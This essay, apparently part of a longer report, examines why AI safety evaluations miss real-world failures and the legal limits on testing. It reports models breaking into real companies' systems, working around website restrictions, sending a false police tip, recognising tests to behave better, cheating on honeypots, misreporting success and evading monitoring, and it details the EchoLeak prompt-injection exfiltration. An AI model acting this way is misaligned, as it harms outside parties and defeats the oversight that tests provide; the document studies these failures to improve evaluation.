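By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers all four. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

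Nobody planned these incidents as experiments, and nobody should repeat them on purpose. But they allow a rough comparison with sealed tests, in which a model can reach only machines that the evaluators built. Evaluators learn from a sealed test whether the model can break in, but not what it would do if it found signs that its target was a real company, because the target isn't one and usually holds few such signs.

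Anthropic concluded that the models in the accidents had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A score for hacking skill would not have revealed this poor judgement, because two models with the same score could behave very differently when a supposed practice target starts to look like a real business.

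Neither Anthropic nor the organisations that Claude entered had noticed the accidental breaches before the review. A practice network with nobody guarding it may therefore be realistic for some targets. Four cases are too few to show how common such targets are, and the sample is biased, because a company that quickly blocked the model might never have appeared in a list of breaches.

Another problem, noted by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, is that the party that caused the harm may hold the records needed to work out what happened and have no reason to look at them. Anthropic already had the records, but apparently went through them only because OpenAI had made a disclosure of its own. Other developers could learn whether the same thing has happened to them by regularly searching their old test logs, which would take little effort and require no new permission.

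The accidents have two large weaknesses as a measure of how models behave. First, the instructions were false, so a model that trusted them had some excuse for dismissing signs that the network was real. It might have stopped if its instructions had warned of that possibility. Second, the four incidents can't be turned into a rate without the number of runs in which a model had the same opportunity but didn't take it. The accidents do prove that the behaviour can happen, which is enough to justify a proper test.

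Evaluators could use an isolated network to test whether a model stops attacking a company that appears to be real. They could build a fake company with realistic signs of activity, tell some models that everything is simulated and tell others to check whether it is, then count how many in each group stop. The results would depend on how convincing the fake company is, because a model may recognise the test.

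### What evaluators may miss without the live internet

Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations after the July incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them with stronger barriers, real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for outside companies. The company's initial plans did not include full isolation, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, although a security executive at Accenture told the magazine that isolation was no longer really optional.

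On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *Fortune* reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

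Cutting the connection was reasonable, since the police had not agreed to take part in a test and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". But the October report lists things that Anthropic learned because its models could reach real websites. With the connection gone, a model under evaluation can make only the mistakes that the test's builders have made possible. It can't send a false tip to the police, for example, unless someone has thought to build a mock police website.

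The restrictions on real websites are especially hard to copy. A website may time out, require an account, reject a form without explanation, or forbid automated visitors in a notice that few people read. A model that meets one of these obstacles has to decide whether to stop, ask for help or find a way round. Evaluators can write their own obstacles, but developers may then train later models on similar ones, and real websites will still have obstacles that the evaluators didn't include.

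The suspension covers evaluations, but customers' agents still use the live web. If a new model has a fault that appears only on real sites, Anthropic is now more likely to discover it after release. This moves some of the risk from website owners affected by tests to those affected by products, a much larger group. Careful monitoring of real use could catch the fault early, though in the police case detection and reporting took two months.

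Giving models partial access to the internet again seems better than giving them full access or none. Evaluators could let models read public pages but send nothing, which would restore much of the internet's variety at little risk. For tests that involve forms, purchases or messages, they could recruit website owners who agree to let models make mistakes on their sites. These owners would not be typical, since people with fragile websites would mostly decline, but their sites would still contain surprises that the evaluators had not designed.

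### Testing suppliers with their consent

The most direct remedy is to ask the supplier to cooperate. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further for financial firms that have to run red team tests. Their contracts for technology that supports a critical function must oblige the supplier to take part in the tests. The firm remains responsible for the test.

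Suppliers reasonably object that an attack on shared machines could disrupt customers unconnected to the bank or expose their data. The act addresses this through pooled testing. The bank and the supplier may agree in writing that the supplier will hire the outside testers itself, and several banks that use the same service then share one test, directed by one of them. The supplier goes through one test instead of one for each bank, and can set safeguards for its other customers.

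The advantage of a joint test over a test on a copy is that it runs on the supplier's real systems. Under the European Commission's rules for joint tests, a few of the supplier's staff can join the small group that manages the exercise, while the supplier's defenders know nothing about it. The bank can then find out whether the supplier would notice an intruder and how long it would take to warn its customers.

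Consent still limits what the test can find. A supplier that hires the testers has some influence over where they look, and it may fix known weaknesses before they start. The testers would also need permission from the supplier's own suppliers. If each company in a chain of three agreed half the time, testers could follow an attack through the whole chain in only one case out of eight. Testers may also wait a long time for access that contracts already require, as the Pentagon found with commercial clouds.

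AI developers don't need a new law to copy the approach. A large developer can refuse to buy sales software from a company that won't accept a joint test, and several developers that use the same product could share the cost. Anthropic and its competitors probably rent many of the same business tools, so one pooled test might have found the flaws that Cathedral used, without a dispute over the rules. This would be harder with the maker of the email assistant's plug-in, which may have three engineers and no security team. Its customers would have to pay for the test and perhaps for the repairs.

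### Replicas and what they leave out

When a supplier refuses permission, or when the attacker is a model that might not stop at the agreed boundary, testers can build a replica of the supplier's systems and attack that. Evaluators already test AI hacking skills this way, on practice networks such as AISI's The Last Ones. A replica needs no outside consent if the builders use software they may lawfully run, and testers can break it as often as they like.

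Replicas are best for testing the customer's side. The company could build a fake calendar plug-in, let testers take it over, and see how much mail the assistant then gives away. The result hardly depends on how the real plug-in works inside. But a replica cannot show whether anyone could take over the real plug-in, because its builders don't know which old server the supplier forgot to update. They work from diagrams of the network, and many break-ins start with something the diagrams leave out. If the replica doesn't run the supplier's actual code, it also won't contain the flaws in that code.

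Most practice networks also have no active defenders. On a real network, someone may notice a strange login, cut off the account and start looking for the intruder. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and succeeds every time on an undefended replica. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching each step, the attack would succeed only 60% of the time. With a 20% chance per step, it would succeed 11% of the time. A replica can therefore make an attacker look much too strong, even though its tidy design also hides the easiest way in.

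Paid defenders can narrow the gap, but they know that an exercise is on and have little else to do. A real supplier's staff also have to deal with false alarms, customer complaints and absent colleagues. Evaluators could instead run the same attack against no defenders, a monitoring program and an alert team, and report all three results. That would give a supplier's customers a range to plan with, although only the supplier could tell them where in the range it falls.

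## What is missed when testers cannot use real data?

The red team testing the email assistant has only its twenty invented mailboxes to work on. Privacy law pushes companies towards using invented data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collected personal data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another, and it may process no more than the purpose requires. A manager who could have used invented mail will struggle to justify letting outsiders read real mail. A client's contract may also forbid showing its documents to outsiders.

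Invented data has advantages beyond legality. Evaluators can publish it, give every model the same mailbox, and know exactly where each secret is. But a person or, often now, a language model has to write it, and the result tends to be small and tidy, with secrets usually placed in messages about secrets. A working account may hold 50,000 messages from ten years, including three versions of a contract with different prices and a password in the ninth reply of a thread about lunch.

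Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that fixed benchmarks may also miss failures that appear only in deployment or over longer periods.

### Leaks that depend on where documents sit

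In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let its 365 Copilot assistant summarise emails labelled confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent this. The error affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, so this was more a safeguard failure than a leak to outsiders.

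A test mailbox containing only incoming messages could not have exposed the error. Testers could have found it with an invented mailbox that had a labelled message in Drafts, which no law forbids, but somebody would have had to think of making one. Suppose a company's system has eight kinds of folder, five sensitivity labels and six ways of sharing a document. That makes 240 combinations, and an error may affect only one or two of them. Real mailboxes cover many of these combinations by accident, because thousands of people have filed things in their own ways for years.

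In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the same assistant. This flaw depended on the mailbox in a different way. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked the assistant a question, the assistant searched for relevant material, retrieved the attacker's email along with genuine documents, and followed the hidden instructions. It put internal information into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent the information out. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

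AgentDojo, a widely used public benchmark from 2024, tests how agents respond to hidden instructions in an invented office with emails, a calendar and files. It places the hostile text in material that the agent reads during its task, so it mostly skips the step where an agent searches for relevant material. That step was a large part of the EchoLeak attack, because the hostile email had to be retrieved from among everything else in the account. Aim's researchers covered many topics in one long email so that some part of it would match most questions.

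Testing with an invented mailbox can overstate an attack's chance of success and understate its damage. If the mailbox holds only two hundred messages, the assistant will find the hostile one more easily than it would in a real mailbox. The damage will look too small because the mailbox holds few genuine secrets and no forgotten folder that someone once shared with the whole company.

### How evaluators measure awareness of a test

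Invented data can also let a model recognize that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and evaluators measure it mainly by asking the model directly, reading the reasoning it writes while it works, or examining its internal activity.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI applied the first two methods to GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For the direct question, a separate copy of the model read a finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the working model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work. They compared ordinary tests with real ChatGPT conversations and with replays, in which a model writes a new reply to a real conversation.

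| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench, a coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Model reasons about how its work will be checked | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

The first row measures what a model can work out when asked, which may be far more than it considers during a task. Some cues were obvious to anyone, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms in real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

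The newest figures are higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. That figure comes from one test, and considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

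*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 as 43%. This figure comes from the third method, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores 6 or more, which requires a link between the model's awareness of being tested and a concrete choice it made. The comparable figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% doesn't conflict with the 96%, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on that thought.

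Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable source for these measurements. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. If a future model writes about tests less often, evaluators will not know from that alone whether it suspects tests less often or just writes less down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

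### Does noticing a test change behaviour?

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. It misbehaves at rate b when it doesn't recognise a test and at rate c when it does. The evaluators then measure

(1 − a)b + ac

which is lower than b by a(b − c). If a is 96%, b is 10% and c is 1%, the measured rate is about 1.4%, roughly a seventh of the rate that matters. But if b and c are equal, the result is correct even with a at 100%, and if c is larger than b, the test makes the model look worse than it is. So a figure like 96% cannot show how wrong a test is without an estimate of b − c.

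*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated this difference for two Claude models in a small experiment. peralice put the models in a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, peralice began the prompt by telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". This cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single scenario, so peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without this statement, in which case 34% underestimates b.

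Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws. peralice thinks it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, although it cheats on honeypots only about a third as often. If that is right, comparing the two models on honeypots alone would greatly overstate the improvement.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction in how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. An agent that thinks evaluators want to see whether it can finish a job might push past a warning that it would normally obey.

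Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true objective changed the success rate substantially, and telling them a false one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. This may help explain peralice's result too, since the added line disclosed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. It would not explain why Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the same line.

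Researchers have also tried to reduce a model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives a second-hand account of an experiment that suppressed an internal pattern linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model's output expressed suspicion of a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing an internal pattern can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the increase may be unrelated to test awareness.

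A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained that way is weak evidence that the model searches well.

cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of tests but hardly estimates how this changes its behaviour. That is a fair criticism. Anthropic's score shows that awareness affected a choice, but an honest choice and a dishonest one count the same. The most direct remedy is for developers to publish paired results, with and without a cue that the situation is a test, for each important kind of misbehaviour.

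After Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI evaluation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that it often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid many of these problems by starting from real use. They take a random sample of conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The resulting rates forecast how often these known kinds will occur after release, and the researchers can then check them against real use. These tests keep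 users' spelling mistakes, changes of mind and long histories, so nobody has to invent them.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which it selects from past conversations that went wrong, predicted it correctly in 7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

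For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer in 11 of 20 categories than a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were no better overall. They did better where rates changed more, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. This is still useful because a developer mostly needs a warning when something changes.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking". It appeared with that model and was the only significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT that they knew of during the period. When they later ran their audit on replays, it detected the behaviour, so it would have given a warning before release. Without replays, a test author would have had to imagine the behaviour first. But the flaw was fairly common, and the researchers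 already knew it existed.

The same flaw produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Rare failures are likely to stay hidden. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. Reviewers can improve their odds by choosing which conversations to read. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Selecting such conversations helps reviewers find flaws, but they will overestimate how common those flaws are unless they correct for the selection.

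Outsiders cannot normally get OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of anonymised transcripts from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is modest, but outsiders can run this check without OpenAI's data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for misbehaviour directly in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce's own use. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

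### What the replays leave out

Before the tests, OpenAI automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information. It used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and published only aggregate results. These protections are substantial, but they also change what the tests can find. The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, employees' conversations, software that uses the models directly and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files.

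The exclusions remove much of what matters for the company's email assistant, such as contracts, customer lists and shared folders. A replay can preserve a user's rambling question about a contract, but without the contract itself, testers can't find out whether the assistant would show it to the wrong colleague. Removing identifiers could also hide some leaks. If the software replaces every account number with the same placeholder, nobody can check whether the model gave one customer another customer's number.

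Some privacy risk remains after names are removed. A user might mention their town of 50,000 people, a job that one resident in 500 does and an illness that one in 1,000 has. If the job and the illness are unrelated, the expected number of residents with both is 0.1, so a neighbour who knows one such person can be fairly sure who the user is. In 2006 the internet company AOL published millions of search queries with users' names replaced by numbers, and *New York Times* reporters soon identified one user from her searches. OpenAI did not publish its conversations, so far fewer people could try this, but a staff member or an intruder with access to the text still could.

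Automatic removal also misses some private information. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal details in unexpected places in WildChat, such as translation requests. They also point out that software that looks for names and numbers misses sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences or drug use. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people mentioned in a conversation.

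### Making a simulated office convincing

Recorded sessions are harder to replay with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent searches files, runs commands and sends messages. If a new model asks for a file that the old one never opened, the record contains no response to that request. Giving the untested model access to the live systems could cause the harm that evaluators want to predict.

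Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. Without extra help for the simulator, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator was given the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge that could not tell the sessions apart would be expected to pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

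For an email assistant, the equivalent would be a read-only copy of a mail system, with its real folders and permissions. This would make the test much more realistic, but the copy would contain all the private data the evaluators were trying to avoid. The coding result also came from a judge of the same model generation as the simulator. A stronger model might notice differences that this judge missed, and evaluators would need to repeat the check for each new model.

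### Planted records, and tests inside the company

Planted marker records let testers test with the real arrangement of documents without reading the documents. The company invents records, each with a unique string such as a fake account number, and places them in real folders with different labels and permissions. Testers then try to get the assistant to reveal these records to an account that should not have access to them. A program searches the output for the markers and deletes everything else before anyone sees it, because a successful attack may also reveal real records.

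The chance of detecting a flaw depends heavily on the number of markers. If a flaw exposes 2% of folders and the company places markers in folders at random, 20 markers have a 33% chance of including at least one in an exposed folder, and 150 have a 95% chance. Deliberately placing markers in unusual combinations of folder and label should improve those odds. A single marker, in the form of a labelled message in Drafts, would have been enough to detect the Copilot error.

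The method has a longer history in research on whether models memorise their training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), planted random numbers in training text and ranked each one by how likely the model found it compared with every other number that could have filled the same place. Their measure, exposure, is

log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the planted value)

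A planted nine-digit number that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, while one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. Carlini and colleagues also trained a model on emails from the energy company Enron and recovered real credit card and social security numbers from it, so the risk they measured with planted numbers affected real secrets too.

A marker is still simpler than most secrets. News of a planned merger, for example, may be spread over a calendar entry, a hotel booking and two guarded emails. An assistant could reveal the merger by summarising them, without repeating any string that a program could search for. A capable model may also recognise a fake account number as bait, which would give the test the same weakness as any other honeypot.

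Testers can close some of these gaps only by working where the data already is. An outside team can write the attacks, have the company's own staff run them on its systems, and receive only counts of what leaked. The company doesn't have to export anyone's mailbox, but the outside team must trust it to run the tests properly and report bad results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Apollo, which tests models for AI developers, argues mainly that tests shortly before release come too late to catch problems during internal use. The same access would also let evaluators see how real data, permissions and monitoring work together.

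Apollo, which would benefit from such arrangements, argues for them but does not compare what embedded and ordinary evaluators find. Embedded evaluators would also see more private data than outsiders who receive only counts. For the email assistant, a company could start with markers and counts, and let an outsider read real mail only when a result cannot be understood without it.

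## What happens when the law forbids the test itself?

A company can ask its employees for consent to test an email assistant on their real mail, but nobody can consent to a test that creates child sexual abuse material. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess such images even when an AI model has invented the child, so a tester who gets an image model to produce one has committed an offence. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested whether models could produce this material, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", as AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* puts it.

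Under the ban, developers also cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked, as Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

Testers cannot avoid the problem by being careful. Suppose a model produces an illegal image once in every 1,000 attempts by a determined user. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, and those attempts would produce three illegal images on average. US federal law has a defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them. That may protect someone who comes across the material by accident, but it is unlikely to protect a company that deliberately measures how often its model produces such images.

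According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but IWF (2026) found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

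These counts depend on where the charity looks and do not measure how many images better testing would have prevented. Many of the images come from openly available models whose training data included real abuse images, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Products for the general public can produce them too, and testing before release would help most with those products.

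### Testing the parts separately

The best-known substitute is component testing. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, suggests that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can also combine the two. A developer can lawfully test for each ability separately and infer whether the model can combine them. The developer can also try to make the model safer by removing one of the abilities, for example by filtering pictures of children out of the training data.

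Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is on a team studying how well such filtering works. She told Mithani that, in a preliminary result, the team automatically removed about 94% of the training images of a concept, such as children, but the model could still combine that concept with another. Their example was a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for the harmful combination.

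If a training set held a million images of children, the 6% that the filter missed would be 60,000 images, which may be plenty for a model to learn from. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a filter with that miss rate, but it does not show that a nearly perfect filter would fail. Redmiles was also describing unfinished work to a journalist. Children in glasses are common in photographs, so the model may have seen that exact combination in the images the filter missed.

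If component tests show that a model can draw both parts, its developer should assume that it can combine them. The tests are less informative when the model seems unable to draw one part, because they may have failed to elicit that ability.

A bigger weakness is that component tests don't show whether the safeguards work. Finished products usually have some combination of request filters, refusal training and filters on the output images. These are all supposed to block the forbidden combination but allow its harmless parts, so a request for a child in glasses should pass every one. Most general image models can draw children, so their developers most need to know how often the safeguards fail, which can't be measured by drawing the parts separately.

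Developers can lawfully test some safeguards on their own. For example, they could disconnect the image generator and count how many bad requests get past the first filter. This doesn't test the later stages. To test a filter on finished images, they need examples of what it should catch, which few organisations are legally allowed to hold. Ordinary software developers would rerun a failed test the same afternoon, but David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review abuse material.

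### When nobody is sure what the law forbids

Rust-Smith also said that Thorn would do more red teaming and research on particular models, but holds back because there is "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". So the law also deters tests that may be legal. A charity has little reason to risk prosecution to find out which tests are allowed, especially for this crime, where an accusation alone could destroy it.

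Nobody outside the companies knows how much testing the legal uncertainty has prevented, because few discuss it publicly. In 2024 several firms, including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai, committed to principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, says red teams do this work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts do it, but did not explain how.

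Legal limits on testing don't explain every failure. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, undress people in photographs, often down to a bikini or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. A tester could have lawfully discovered that Grok undressed people on request by using a photograph of a consenting adult. That would have shown the product was dangerous, even though the ban on making abuse images prevented a full measurement of the danger to children.

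### Biological and nuclear weapons

Laws on biological weapons leave more room for testing, because asking a model about virology is generally legal. But obtaining or making a weapon is a crime, so testers cannot legally follow a model's advice to the end to see whether it works.

The cheapest substitute for a forbidden test is a set of questions. WMDP, a benchmark from 2024, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and computer security. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, now an old model, scored about 44%. Such scores show that a model has knowledge an attacker might want, but an unskilled person may still be unable to use it.

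To study whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work, researchers give them harmless work that needs similar skills. In a trial published in 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it.

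Those percentages amount to four or five people in each group. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would have needed more than 300 people per group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, and today's models are much stronger.

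Secrecy creates a different problem for nuclear weapons. US law classifies information about their design from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. A developer's own testers may therefore be unable to tell whether a model's alarming answer is correct, and a government expert who can tell may not be allowed to explain. In 2024 Anthropic began letting the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, test its models in a classified setting. The two later built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. In early tests, it classified about 96% of invented conversations correctly. The public has to take most of this on trust, but somebody can lawfully ask the real question and judge the answer. Developers have had no such arrangement for abuse images.

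### Outsiders and computer-misuse law

People who test another company's model face a different kind of law, under which testing is usually legal if the owner permits it. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. It is less clear how the law applies to researchers who have an ordinary account but break the terms of service, for example by trying to get round a model's safeguards. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law when it ruled for a police officer who had searched a database he was entitled to use, but for an improper purpose. The court left open whether a limit written only in a contract can make access unauthorised.

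The US Justice Department reduced the risk in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people under this law for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for a security flaw or fixing one, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make products or their users safer. The policy does not protect someone who demands money to keep quiet about a flaw.

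The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a state can still bring charges under its own law and a company can still sue. A later administration can withdraw the policy. It also fits AI research poorly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, points out that researchers also test models for discrimination, inaccuracy and fake intimate images, which may not count as security flaws. The policy probably covers a researcher who tricks the email assistant into leaking a file, but it may not cover one who shows that a recruitment model marks down older applicants.

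### What the Copyright Office settled

US copyright law can also affect testers, because it forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions every three years. AI researchers asked for one in the round that ended in 2024, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters in support of legal protection.

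The request for an exemption failed, partly because the Copyright Office considered that several common methods do not bypass a lock and so need no exemption from this part of the law. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, these methods are jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how many requests a user may send. The center has a stake in the outcome, since its Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification.

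Shortly before the ruling, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films. It then banned the two accounts he opened to finish the work. On the Copyright Office's reading, opening those accounts would not by itself break the rule on technical locks, but Midjourney could still close them and accuse him of breaking its terms. A researcher who has to defeat encryption to study a model's bias, for example, also remains at risk. The next review is due in 2027.

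### The safe harbour proposal, and what developers promise now

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue independent researchers who test their models in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close the researchers' accounts for that testing. They called the first promise a legal safe harbour and the second a technical safe harbour. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

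The second promise matters because companies rarely sue researchers, whereas an automated system can close an account within minutes of a suspicious prompt. It is also harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same words and anyone can claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance, or at least give suspended users a proper appeal. Either would take companies some effort, but neither requires them to trust everyone who claims to be a researcher.

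By 2026 the legal promise had become fairly common. Microsoft and Anthropic offer it to testers who follow their rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard wording for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to take legal action, and to give researchers a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service.

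These promises cover only the company's own systems, often with exclusions, and researchers may have questions that the published rules don't cover. For example, Feffer and colleagues got no reply to their requests to test closed models. Above all, a company can waive its own right to sue but not the criminal law. Even full permission from a developer would be no defence for a researcher who got its model to produce an abuse image.

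### The UK's testing defence

Only a legislature can remove that last obstacle completely, and the UK has begun to do so. The bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* already included a narrow power to authorise tests of image generators built for abuse. In November 2025 ministers proposed to widen that power to cover technology in general and more kinds of illegal material. As passed, the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences.

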